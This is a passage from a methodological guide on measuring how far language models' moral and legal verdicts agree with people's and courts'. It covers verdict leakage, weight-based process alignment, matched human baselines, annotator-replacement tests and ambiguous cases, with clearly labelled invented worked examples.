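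The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios were easy to get because people rated 14 of the scenarios clearly unethical, 16 clearly ethical, and none in between. A program that gave every scenario in the first group −4 and every scenario in the second +4 would have a correlation of about 0.99 with people's ratings.

Some of the reworded scenarios are absurd, such as a man who stops his wife from "interacting with aliens". People's average ratings for these were often near zero, so part of the 2.20-point change may reflect puzzlement. Participants also seem to have misread some items, since their average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" was 1.76, on the ethical side of the scale. All four models are also old, and a current model would probably notice most of the changed words. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can have this failure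 despite a high agreement score than that today's models still have it.

### Noticing a change and responding as people do

A model can take a new fact into account but give it a different weight than people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule. It varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victim's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

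In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers shifted most when the person affected was close to them (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8.3 points). Most models' answers shifted most when the text spelled out the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether its answers shifted on the same dilemmas as theirs. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50%, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.20. With only 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, so these figures aren't enough to rank the models.

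An evaluator also has to decide whether the model's verdicts should change for the same reasons people's do. For example, people are more willing to break a rule for their own family. A user may want a personal assistant to share that tendency, but nobody should want it in a system that decides benefit claims.

### Edits that should change nothing

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One model rewrote the dilemmas without changing the conflict, and four others said who was at fault.

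| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| One trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| A remark that casts the narrator in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| The story retold from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| No change to the story, but the model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |

When asked the same unedited question three times, the models changed their verdict at least once on 8.3% of the dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the trivial edits had little effect beyond this noise. But the 7.5% figure for trivial edits comes from comparing one new answer with the model's usual answer. Asking the unedited question just once more would probably change fewer than 8.3% of verdicts, so the trivial edits may have had a small effect. Evaluators should measure noise the same way they measure the effect of edits.

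Retelling the story clearly had a larger effect, but the cause is uncertain. The retold versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary and came with adapted instructions, and the last row shows that changing the instructions can matter almost as much as retelling the story. Nobody measured how often people would change their own verdicts after reading a retold story.

Most of the instability was in close cases. Edits changed 54.0% of the verdicts that had originally blamed nobody, compared with 8.9% of those that had blamed only the other person. Four models that reason at length before answering were also unstable, changing 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the prompt format.

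### Comparing stated reasons

An evaluator can't try every possible edit, but the reasons people and models give can suggest which ones to try. Machidon and colleagues collected such reasons for 500 short items from ETHICS, a set of moral questions, using 100 items for each of five kinds of moral judgment. Three people from a pool of five labelled each item. The three leading models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority's label on 88–89% of the items.

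For three of the five kinds of case, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. In the duty cases, someone asks about a duty and hears an excuse. The annotator says whether the excuse is reasonable and gives the main reason. If the case raises a moral issue, the annotator may also select any of ten principles, such as keeping promises, avoiding harm and showing respect. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number at least one side chose. If a person chooses promises and harm and a model chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one out of three, or 0.33.

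| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Between leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duty cases | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason, duty cases | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Main reason, justice cases | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

(The last two rows give the share of pairs that chose the same reason.)

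Even beside an agreement score of 88%, an overlap of 0.235 between people and models is, on its own, weak evidence that models apply different principles. People overlapped with each other by only 0.265, so the models were almost as close to people as people were to one another. The 0.235 also includes four smaller open models, so it doesn't describe the leading ones alone.

In the duty cases, people's and models' main reasons differ more clearly. People most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the models most often called the situation morally wrong (about 56%). In one item, a driver says he isn't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

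These two reasons lead to different answers in other cases. If the driver says instead that he bought the car yesterday, the excuse is still irrelevant, but a model that rejected the original excuse only because of the theft may now accept it. If he says that he stole the car and that the booth takes only cards, he has a good excuse for not paying cash, but the same model may still reject it. Testing both versions can help an evaluator tell which reason led to the model's original verdict.

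### The same praise for different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports a sharper difference in how people and models see a whistleblower. In the scenario, a doctor either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales, and the researchers compared these ratings with people's ratings from an earlier study. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud.

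| Rating of the doctor | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility towards a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both gave a higher character rating to a doctor who reported the fraud. But people also suspected more hostility and saw no greater wish to help, while every model rated the doctor as kinder. People who saw more hostility also tended to give a lower character rating, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. If emails showed that the doctor had a grudge against the colleague, people's character ratings would probably fall more than the models' ratings. The study didn't test this, and the link may be weaker partly because the models tended to give ratings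 near the top of the scale.

Overall agreement can hide a model's failure to make a distinction. Across the four versions of the story, Llama 3.1 8B's character ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of one group of people, but it rated a doctor who kept quiet (4.09) almost the same as one who went to the newspaper (4.08).

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Both models and people may decide for one reason and give another. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat their annotations as the reasons that people and models express, not as evidence of what caused the labels. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification has value only if the model would treat it as equally binding in similar cases.

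An evaluator can test this by changing the facts the model cites. If a model says that Adair should win because two colleagues made the same error and kept their jobs, the evaluator can change the complaint so that they lost their jobs too. If the model still sides with her for an unrelated reason, the colleagues weren't essential to its decision. They may still have contributed to it, because the timing of the dismissal might be enough by itself for the model to side with her. The evaluator should then change the timing alone, and then change both facts together.

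Reasons in free text also need a scoring guide. *MoReBench* (2025) scored models' reasoning about moral scenarios against criteria written for each scenario. Two human experts independently judged whether responses met the criteria, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.75. That is high enough to make such scoring practical, although a model can mention every important consideration without basing its verdict on any of them.

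### Estimating weights from decisions

Another method ignores explanations and uses many decisions to work out how much each fact counted. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) use *process alignment* to mean how similarly a model and an institution weigh the facts. They measure it in four steps.

1. Describe every case with the same list of features, such as whether the claimant has a written record.
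2. Fit a logistic regression to the institution's decisions. This gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present in a case, and converts the total into a probability. Weller and Barkett use a version called ridge regression, which keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support large ones.
3. Have the model decide the same cases, and fit the same kind of regression to its decisions.
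4. Compare the two lists of weights using cosine similarity.

For each feature, the evaluator multiplies the institution's weight by the model's, and then adds up the products. The cosine is this sum divided by the lengths of the two lists, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

cosine = sum of (institution's weight × model's weight) / (length of institution's list × length of model's list)

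A cosine of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, 0 means they have no overall similarity, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. Here are invented weights for claims like Adair's, where a positive number favours the employee.

| Feature | Tribunal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written record of the report | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Colleagues treated more leniently | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Employee has a lawyer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
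| Cosine with the tribunal | | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Model A's weights are each twice the tribunal's, so the proportions are the same. Model B puts most of its weight on the lawyer. The products of its weights and the tribunal's add up to 1, and both weight vectors have length √5, so the cosine is 1/5.

The method works badly when two features nearly always occur together. If every claimant with a record also has a lawyer, the evaluator can't tell from the decisions which one mattered, and ridge regression will tend to split the weight between them. Models A and B could then get similar weights. To tell the models apart, the evaluator has to write some cases in which a claimant has a record but no lawyer, or a lawyer but no record.

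### A close match with a human rights court

Weller and Barkett's first study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten models decided the cases from these descriptions. The cosine similarity between the weights a model gave the features and the weights the court gave them ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini.

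The models also decided the cases after reading a description of the court's weights, and again after reading how their own weights had differed from the court's. The description raised GPT-5.4-nano's cosine by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. The comparison also helped Haiku, but it lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's cosine, which had started at 0.84, by 0.35. Across the ten models and three conditions, models with weights closer to the court's tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85.

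This correlation supports the method less than it appears to. Decision-makers who give similar weights to the same features will usually reach the same verdicts, so some correlation is to be expected. And when the two measures are this closely related, the weights add little to what accuracy already shows about which models match the court. The court's weights also describe its decisions only roughly, since the regression fitted to those decisions had an AUC of 0.714.

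### Leakage through the features

The features probably contain leaked answers too. GPT-5.4-mini coded them for cases from a collection that Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) released with *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. The collection's only account of each case is the list of facts from the court's judgment. Weller and Barkett don't say which text GPT-5.4-mini read, but it was almost certainly these judge-written facts.

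Converting text into yes-or-no features removes the judge's phrasing but not the judge's conclusions. If the court found a violation, it may describe years of unexplained inactivity at length, and the coder will mark "serious delay". If the court found no violation in an equally slow case, it may explain each postponement, and the coder may leave "serious delay" unmarked.

This can raise accuracy and process alignment together. Suppose half of the cases are violations and a model decides based on delay alone. The court also considers whether the applicant lacked a lawyer, which was true in 60% of violations and 40% of other cases.

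| | Features coded from earlier documents | Features coded from the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Violations marked "serious delay" | 60% | 80% |
| Other cases marked "serious delay" | 40% | 20% |
| Court's weight for delay | 0.81 | 2.77 |
| Court's weight for lack of a lawyer | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Model's agreement with the court | 60% | 80% |
| Cosine between their weights | 0.71 | 0.96 |

(The weights are the natural logarithms of the odds ratios. For delay in the first column, the calculation is ln[(0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6)] = 0.81. This assumes that the two features are unrelated among violations and among other cases, and ignores the ridge adjustment.)

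The model follows the same rule in both columns. Its agreement rises because the delay feature now contains part of the verdict. The cosine rises because the leak inflates the regression's estimate of the court's weight on delay, making delay appear to be the court's main concern. A model that relied on a feature without a leak would gain nothing on agreement, and its cosine would fall. So if some models rely on leaky features more than others, the leak alone will produce a correlation between process alignment and accuracy.

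Nobody has measured how much of the 0.85 arose this way. An evaluator could do so by coding the same features from the applicant's summary and the government's reply, then repeating the analysis. Ideally, the coder would also not be one of the models under test. GPT-5.4-mini both coded the features and had the highest cosine, although Grok 4.1 Fast was only 0.002 behind.

### Credit decisions that nobody recorded

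Weller and Barkett's second study concerns consumer credit in Germany. They treat a well-known dataset of 1,000 borrowers as a record of a bank's past decisions, and warn that the bank's officers may have disadvantaged women, older applicants or foreign workers. If so, a model that matched the bank's weights perfectly might be copying its discrimination. They argue that the evaluator should then use the weights to audit the bank and the model, not as a target.

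Five models classified the borrowers as good or bad risks. On a balanced set of 600, the models were right 44–54% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the regression, and their cosines ranged from −0.25 to 0.06. When the researchers described the weights they had derived from the data, the models relied more on ordinary financial facts. The average share of weight on the borrower's checking account, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.35. Reliance on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth. Weller and Barkett say they can't yet tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were unable to adopt an unfamiliar policy.

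A larger problem is that the data don't contain the bank's decisions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts a corrected version, defines the outcome as whether the borrower complied with the contract. The weights that the study attributes to the bank therefore reflect what predicted repayment. *South German Credit Data*, the documentation of another copy, reports that the loans date from 1973–1975 and that bad loans are heavily overrepresented. Because the data cover only actual loans, they also can't show whether the bank unfairly refused other people. The low cosines are evidence that the models predicted repayment poorly, not that they would disagree with a loan officer.

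Discrimination is still a concern, because a lender that adopted these weights would let a person's sex or foreign-worker status affect the decision, whatever the bank's officers did in the 1970s.

In the same study, DeepSeek-v3.2 called 5.5% of the borrowers good risks and GPT-5.4-mini called 68% of them good, yet their accuracies were similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. This difference is visible without the regression, so an evaluator should compare how often each model gives each verdict before estimating any weights.

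Weller and Barkett also compared the fitted weights with the models' own ratings of each feature's importance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. Without guidance, its fitted weight for that feature was 0.15, slightly above the 0.13 in the repayment data. With guidance, the weight was 0.03, and only this figure clearly conflicts with the model's ratings. Even so, a company that audited only the explanations could misjudge how much foreign-worker status affected the decisions.

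### How closely the reasons need to match

A model shouldn't be expected to give the same reasons as people, because people who agree on a verdict don't always share reasons themselves. Judges on the same panel sometimes agree on the result but write separate opinions about why, and the annotators in the duty cases shared few principles with one another. The model's overlap with people should therefore be compared with the overlap between people. If the model's overlap is much lower, its reasons are unusual, and if it is much higher, the model may be reflecting one typical view and missing the variety in people's reasons.

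Unusual reasons may also be good ones. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so an evaluator should ask whether a model is reasonable instead of whether it matches a reference. In their sense, a reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them adequately, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. In Adair's case, the evaluator could show employment lawyers the model's reasons without saying who wrote them, and ask whether a tribunal could properly have relied on them. The model could pass even if none of the lawyers would have chosen the same reasons.

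For some uses, only the model's decision matters. A law firm might use a model to choose which complaints its lawyers read first. If the urgent ones reach the top of the pile, the firm has little need to know why, because a lawyer will read every complaint anyway. By checking a fresh sample every month, the firm will notice if the model starts to go wrong after a change, such as a charity giving every claimant a lawyer. But if the model decides the claims itself, the same check will find the fault only after some people have received the wrong decision.

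## Scoring agreement and reporting what it supports

An agreement score averages over every case in a test, so a model can score well by reading leaked answers even if it judges the other cases badly. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 1,000 unfair dismissal claims like Adair's. The employee won half of them, and 300 of the inputs leak the verdict.

### Splitting the headline score

Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on leaky cases and on clean cases, weighted by how common each kind is:

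agreement = (share leaky × accuracy on leaky cases) + (share clean × accuracy on clean cases)

Model A is right on 95% of the leaky cases and 65% of the clean ones, so it scores 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 65% = 74.0%. Model B is right on 70% and 73%, so it scores 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 73% = 72.1%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 300 leaky cases | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy on 700 clean cases | 65% | 73% |
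| Agreement on all 1,000 | 74.0% | 72.1% |
| Kappa on all 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Kappa on the clean cases | 0.30 | 0.46 |

(The kappas assume that verdicts and answers are evenly split between the two sides, in the clean cases as well as overall, so the expected agreement is 0.5.)

Model B ranks second overall, although it scores 8 points higher on the cases that require judgment. Kappa for the whole test gives the same misleading order, and only scoring those cases separately shows Model B's advantage.

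A scores 25 points higher than B on leaky cases and 8 points lower on clean ones, so it leads overall only when leaky cases make up more than 8/33 of the test, or about 24%. Annotators marked 25.6% of the UK tribunal claims as leaky, which would be just enough for A to lead. On a dataset with a leaky share below 24%, B would lead, much as the leading models changed in Multi-Legal-Bench after masking.

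The evaluator should give a margin of error for each comparison. If the two models' results were separate samples, the 95% interval would run from about −2 to +6 for A's overall lead of 1.9 points, and from about 3 to 13 for B's lead on clean cases. (Both models answered the same cases, so a paired test would usually give narrower intervals.) The evidence that B judges better is therefore stronger than the evidence that A scores better.

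### Leaks that the annotators miss

In practice nobody knows exactly which cases leak. Suppose the annotators catch 240 of the 300. The other 60 stay in the apparently clean subset, which has 760 cases. A gets 455 of the truly clean cases right and 57 of the 60 missed ones, so its apparent clean score is 512/760, or 67.4%. B's is 553/760, or 72.8%. B's lead shrinks from 8 points to 5.4 because missed leaks help whichever model uses leaks more.

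If two annotators work separately, we can roughly estimate how many leaks both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Say the first marks 180 cases, the second marks 150, and 90 cases are on both lists. The first annotator found 90 of the second's 150, or 60%. If that annotator finds 60% of all leaks, there are about 180/0.6 = 300 in total. Together they found 180 + 150 − 90 = 240, so both missed about 60.

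The evaluator can then remove those 60 cases from A's apparent score, assuming A was right on 95% of them, which gives (512 − 57)/700 = 65%. The true number of leaks is probably above 300, because subtle leaks tend to escape both annotators. Missed leaks are also likely to be weaker hints than the ones people noticed, and if A is right on fewer than 95% of them, the correction subtracts too much.

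### Why the same cases make a better comparison

A's 30-point gap between leaky and clean cases could overstate or understate the effect of the leaks, because leaky cases may be easier or harder than clean ones for other reasons. For example, a tribunal that has to settle many disputed facts writes more findings, which creates more chances for a leak, and such cases are probably harder than average.

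Masking the leaked words in the same cases avoids this problem. Suppose that masking them in the 300 cases lowers A's accuracy from 95% to 62% and B's from 70% to 69%. A's 33-point drop is slightly larger than the estimate from the subsets, because these cases were a little harder for it than the clean ones. If masking unrelated words instead lowers A's accuracy from 95% to 94%, about one of those 33 points comes from the gaps in the text. When the masked answers replace the originals, A scores 64.1% on all 1,000 cases and B scores 71.8%.

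### How high a score could go

B's 73% on clean cases may be better than it looks, because no model could reach 100% unless tribunals were perfectly consistent. Suppose 140 of the 700 clean cases could reasonably go either way and tribunals split evenly on them. Even a model that matched the verdict in the other 560 cases would match only half of these 140, for a score of 630/700, or 90%.

A model can also agree with verdicts more often than another tribunal would. If tribunals would split 70–30 on each of those 140 cases, a model that always gave the more common answer would score 94%, while a second tribunal hearing all 700 cases afresh would match the first about 92% of the time. The model scores higher because it never gives the less common answer. *Judge's Verdict* found that four of 54 models agreed with human graders unusually often by human standards, and says this may reflect either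 greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the task. Their average kappas were 0.804 to 0.813, only slightly above the 0.801 between humans.

A low score may also reflect the labels more than the model. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) had an AI judge decide whether chatbots had given up a position when faced with philosophical arguments. On 30 responses that two people both labelled, the judge's kappa with the humans was 0.405 to 0.469, which many readers would call weak, but the two people's kappa with each other was only 0.395. They agreed on 21 of the 30, and with so few items their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. An evaluator who wants to use human agreement as a limit should measure it on at least a hundred items.

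### Models that agree with each other

Agreement among models can't replace agreement among people. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's model o1 changed the names and reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with instructions to make both arguments equally strong and not to hint at the result. The researchers then asked three leading models of 2024 who should win, putting each case to each model 20 times.

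| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the court | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and the court | 52.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and the court | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 71.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 70.0% |

If the models' errors had been unrelated, two models that each match the court about half the time would also match each other about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted each case towards one side, or that similar training led the models to similar answers. A shared habit would also raise agreement, since two models that each pick the party named first in 80% of cases will agree on 68% of them by chance. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who substituted a majority vote of these models for the court's verdict would not have measured agreement with the court.

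The researchers didn't expect scores near 100%, since the judges had disagreed. When a three-judge panel splits 2–1, a judge picked at random matches the result only 67% of the time, even though that judge's own vote counts toward the result. The instruction to balance the arguments may also have pushed the models' scores closer to 50% by removing whatever had made one side's case better. But scores this low are good evidence that the summaries contained no leak that these models could use.

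Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's conclusion that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did slightly better than chance, and Gemini 1.5 worse, is doubtful. Their margin of error, about one point, treats each model's 10,000 answers as independent, but the 20 answers to each question are nearly one answer repeated. With 500 questions, the margin is about four points, and none of the three scores differs clearly from 50%. Repeated answers are still useful for measuring a model's consistency. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how much weight they gave the same arguments.

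### Building a human baseline on the same input

When an evaluator builds a matched-input human baseline, small differences between the people's task and the model's can favour one side.

1. People read exactly what the model reads, after any shortening or masking. If the model gets worked examples, or is told how often employees win, so do they.
2. They answer the same question, such as who ought to win.
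3. At least three people with suitable expertise decide each case separately, without looking it up, and say if they recognise it.
4. Different people read the original and masked versions, since nobody can forget a leak after reading it.
5. The evaluator splits their scores into leaky and clean cases, as for the models.

Annotation can be fairly quick when the inputs are short. The UK tribunal annotators had a minute and a half per claim, and at that rate each lawyer would need about 25 hours for 1,000 cases.

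Suppose three employment lawyers do this and, on average, match the tribunal on 76% of the leaky cases and 72% of the clean ones, or 73.2% overall. Model A's overall score is 0.8 points higher than theirs and Model B's is 1.1 points lower, so someone could report that A decides dismissal claims better than lawyers. On the clean cases, however, A scores 7 points lower than the lawyers and B scores one point higher.

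A may use the leaks better than lawyers do for two reasons. A lawyer who has to say who ought to win may deliberately disregard the tribunal's opinion of the manager's evidence. Models can also learn cues that people would never notice, such as the word "represented" in the human rights cases. If a second group of lawyers matches the tribunal on 71% of the masked cases, the leaks raised the lawyers' agreement by about 5 points and A's by 33.

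The evaluator should also say whether the baseline is the average lawyer or the lawyers' majority vote. If three lawyers were each right 72% of the time and made unrelated errors, their majority would be right 81% of the time. Real lawyers tend to find the same cases difficult, so the gain would be smaller, but it could easily change whether a model "beats humans".

### Testing whether a model could take an annotator's place

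*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a formal test of whether a model represents a group of people as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The steps below apply it to Model B and the three lawyers on 100 masked cases.

1. Leave out the first lawyer. For each case, count how many of the other two agree with B and how many agree with the lawyer who was left out.
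2. Say B does better on 15 cases, the lawyer does better on 20, and they tie on 65. B is then at least as good on 80% of cases, and the lawyer on 85%.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the time and money that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether B's 80% is significantly above 85% minus the allowance.
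5. Repeat for the other lawyers, correcting for the number of tests. B passes if it wins against at least half of them.

B is 5 points behind the first lawyer, with a standard error of about 6 points. With an allowance ε of 20 points, B is within the limit by two and a half standard errors and passes. With an allowance of 10 points, B is within the limit by less than one standard error, which is too small a margin to pass. If the other two comparisons look the same, the result of the whole test depends only on ε.

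This sensitivity also appears in real data. Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models. All four failed on every dataset but one when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3. Saving money is a sensible reason to accept slightly worse labels for a research dataset but a poor reason to call a model aligned, so an evaluator making that claim should set ε to 0 or close to it. The average share of cases on which the model does at least as well as the lawyer left out doesn't depend on ε and is a better figure for comparing models.

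A model can also do well on this test by repeating a common label. In a dataset of rated summaries, human annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model was the only one to give that score about as often. It passed on consistency and had the highest average for the whole dataset, although its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.12. Correlation, on the other hand, can be high even when agreement is low. *Judge's Verdict* describes a grader that marks everything slightly too low and gets a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

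When there is only one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less expert annotators and testing whether they or the model match the expert better. Here the tribunal is the expert and the lawyers are the other annotators, so the method provides a statistical test for the matched-input baseline. Calderon and colleagues warn that weak annotators make a model look good, so the report has to include who the annotators were and how well they agreed with each other.

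The original test requires each annotator to label many of the same items, which is rare in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the group falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where chance agreement is 0, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04.

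The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. On Scruples, a set of everyday moral dilemmas, agreement among people was 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, while replacing one with Qwen3 14B lowered it to 0.10. One set of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check whether the test's results were correct. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

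The test means little when people hardly agree, because the allowance grows with human disagreement. In simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs. A model can also pass by following the larger of two groups of annotators and ignoring the smaller one. If both views matter, the evaluator should test each group separately.

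Neither test detects leakage. If three lawyers and a model all read that Adair "failed to establish" her account, they will probably agree that she lost, and the model will look like an excellent substitute for a lawyer. The evaluator should run these tests on masked or clean cases.

### Cases with more than one defensible answer

Measures of disagreement usually assume that each person has one answer in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which one person may find several answers reasonable, perhaps because the question is vague or the text omits context. Most studies make people choose one answer anyway, which discards information that more data can't recover. If 50 of 100 lawyers choose Adair, perhaps half think only she can win and half think only the depot can, or perhaps all 100 think either result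 is defensible and picked at random.

The loss can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 20 are open either way, and lawyers who have to choose always give the employee the benefit of the doubt.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 clear cases | 80 | 72 |
| Matches the lawyers' choice in the 20 open cases | 0 | 20 |
| Agreement with the lawyers' single choices | 80% | 92% |
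| Share of answers that the lawyers consider defensible | 100% | 92% |

Model C interprets every case as the lawyers do but decides for the employer in doubtful cases. Model D makes eight real mistakes, yet it scores 12 points higher than Model C on the usual measure.

Guerdan and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring on 11 rating tasks and found that choosing an AI judge by single answers could mean picking one that performed about 30% worse. In their most striking example, a task of spotting toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with single answers, while Mistral Small, the best judge by their preferred measure, ranked second to last.

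That example is less certain than it sounds, because the dataset recorded only single choices. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers had to assume how often people who hadn't marked a comment as toxic would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. With an assumed rate of 0%, Claude's decisions matched the human standard 61% of the time and Mistral's 6%. With a rate of 30%, the figures were 55% and 84%. The ranking can therefore depend on a rate nobody measured, so the example doesn't establish which judge was better.

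The remedy is to ask people for every verdict they consider defensible, or to add an option such as "either side could properly win". In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with such an option worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The evaluator can then count any defensible verdict as correct, but a guess is also more likely to be counted as correct. If either verdict is defensible in 20 of 100 cases, a coin toss gives a defensible answer 60% of the time.

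Scoring the open cases separately may be clearer. Suppose the lawyers consider 140 of the 700 clean cases open, and the models and the lawyers all match the tribunal on half of them. On the remaining 560, A scores 68.8%, B scores 78.8% and the lawyers average 77.5%. B's lead over A grows from 8 points to 10 because the open cases, on which both models scored the same, no longer narrow the gap.

### A one-page report

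The invented results fit on a page. A reader needs all of it to decide what the 74.0% and 72.1% mean.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Given the same text as a lawyer, the model decides unfair dismissal claims as tribunals do |
| Cases | 1,000 decided claims; the employee won 500; settled and withdrawn claims excluded |
| Input 1: complaint and employer's reply | Both parties filed these before the hearing |
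| Input 2: summary of the evidence | A language model wrote it from the judgment, so it dates from after the decision; all known leaks are here |
| No-model baselines | Always naming the employer: 50%. Keyword scan: 56%, or 50% after masking |
| Headline agreement | A: 74.0% (kappa 0.48). B: 72.1% (kappa 0.44) |
| Leak check | Two annotators marked 240 cases; estimated total at least 300; a second review found the other 60 |
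| Split scores | Leaky: A 95%, B 70%. Clean: A 65%, B 73% (margin of error about 3.5 points on each clean score) |
| Same 300 leaky cases, masked | A: 62%. B: 69%. With unrelated words masked instead, A: 94% |
| All 1,000 cases, leaks masked | A: 64.1%. B: 71.8% |
| Memory test | From the case name, court and year alone, A: 52%, B: 51%. On 150 clean cases decided after both models' release, A: 64%, B: 73% |
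| Human comparison | Three employment lawyers with the same input averaged 76% on leaky cases and 72% on clean ones; three others averaged 71% on the masked cases |
| Replacement test, 100 masked cases | B passes with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1 |
| Open cases | Lawyers considered 140 clean cases open; on the other 560, A: 68.8%, B: 78.8%, lawyers: 77.5% |
| Reasons | Not tested |
| Conclusion allowed | Where reviewers found no leak, B matches tribunals about as often as lawyers who read the same text, and A does so less often. The summaries come from judgments, so the result doesn't show that either model can forecast a ruling. It also doesn't show that either model decides for reasons a tribunal would accept |
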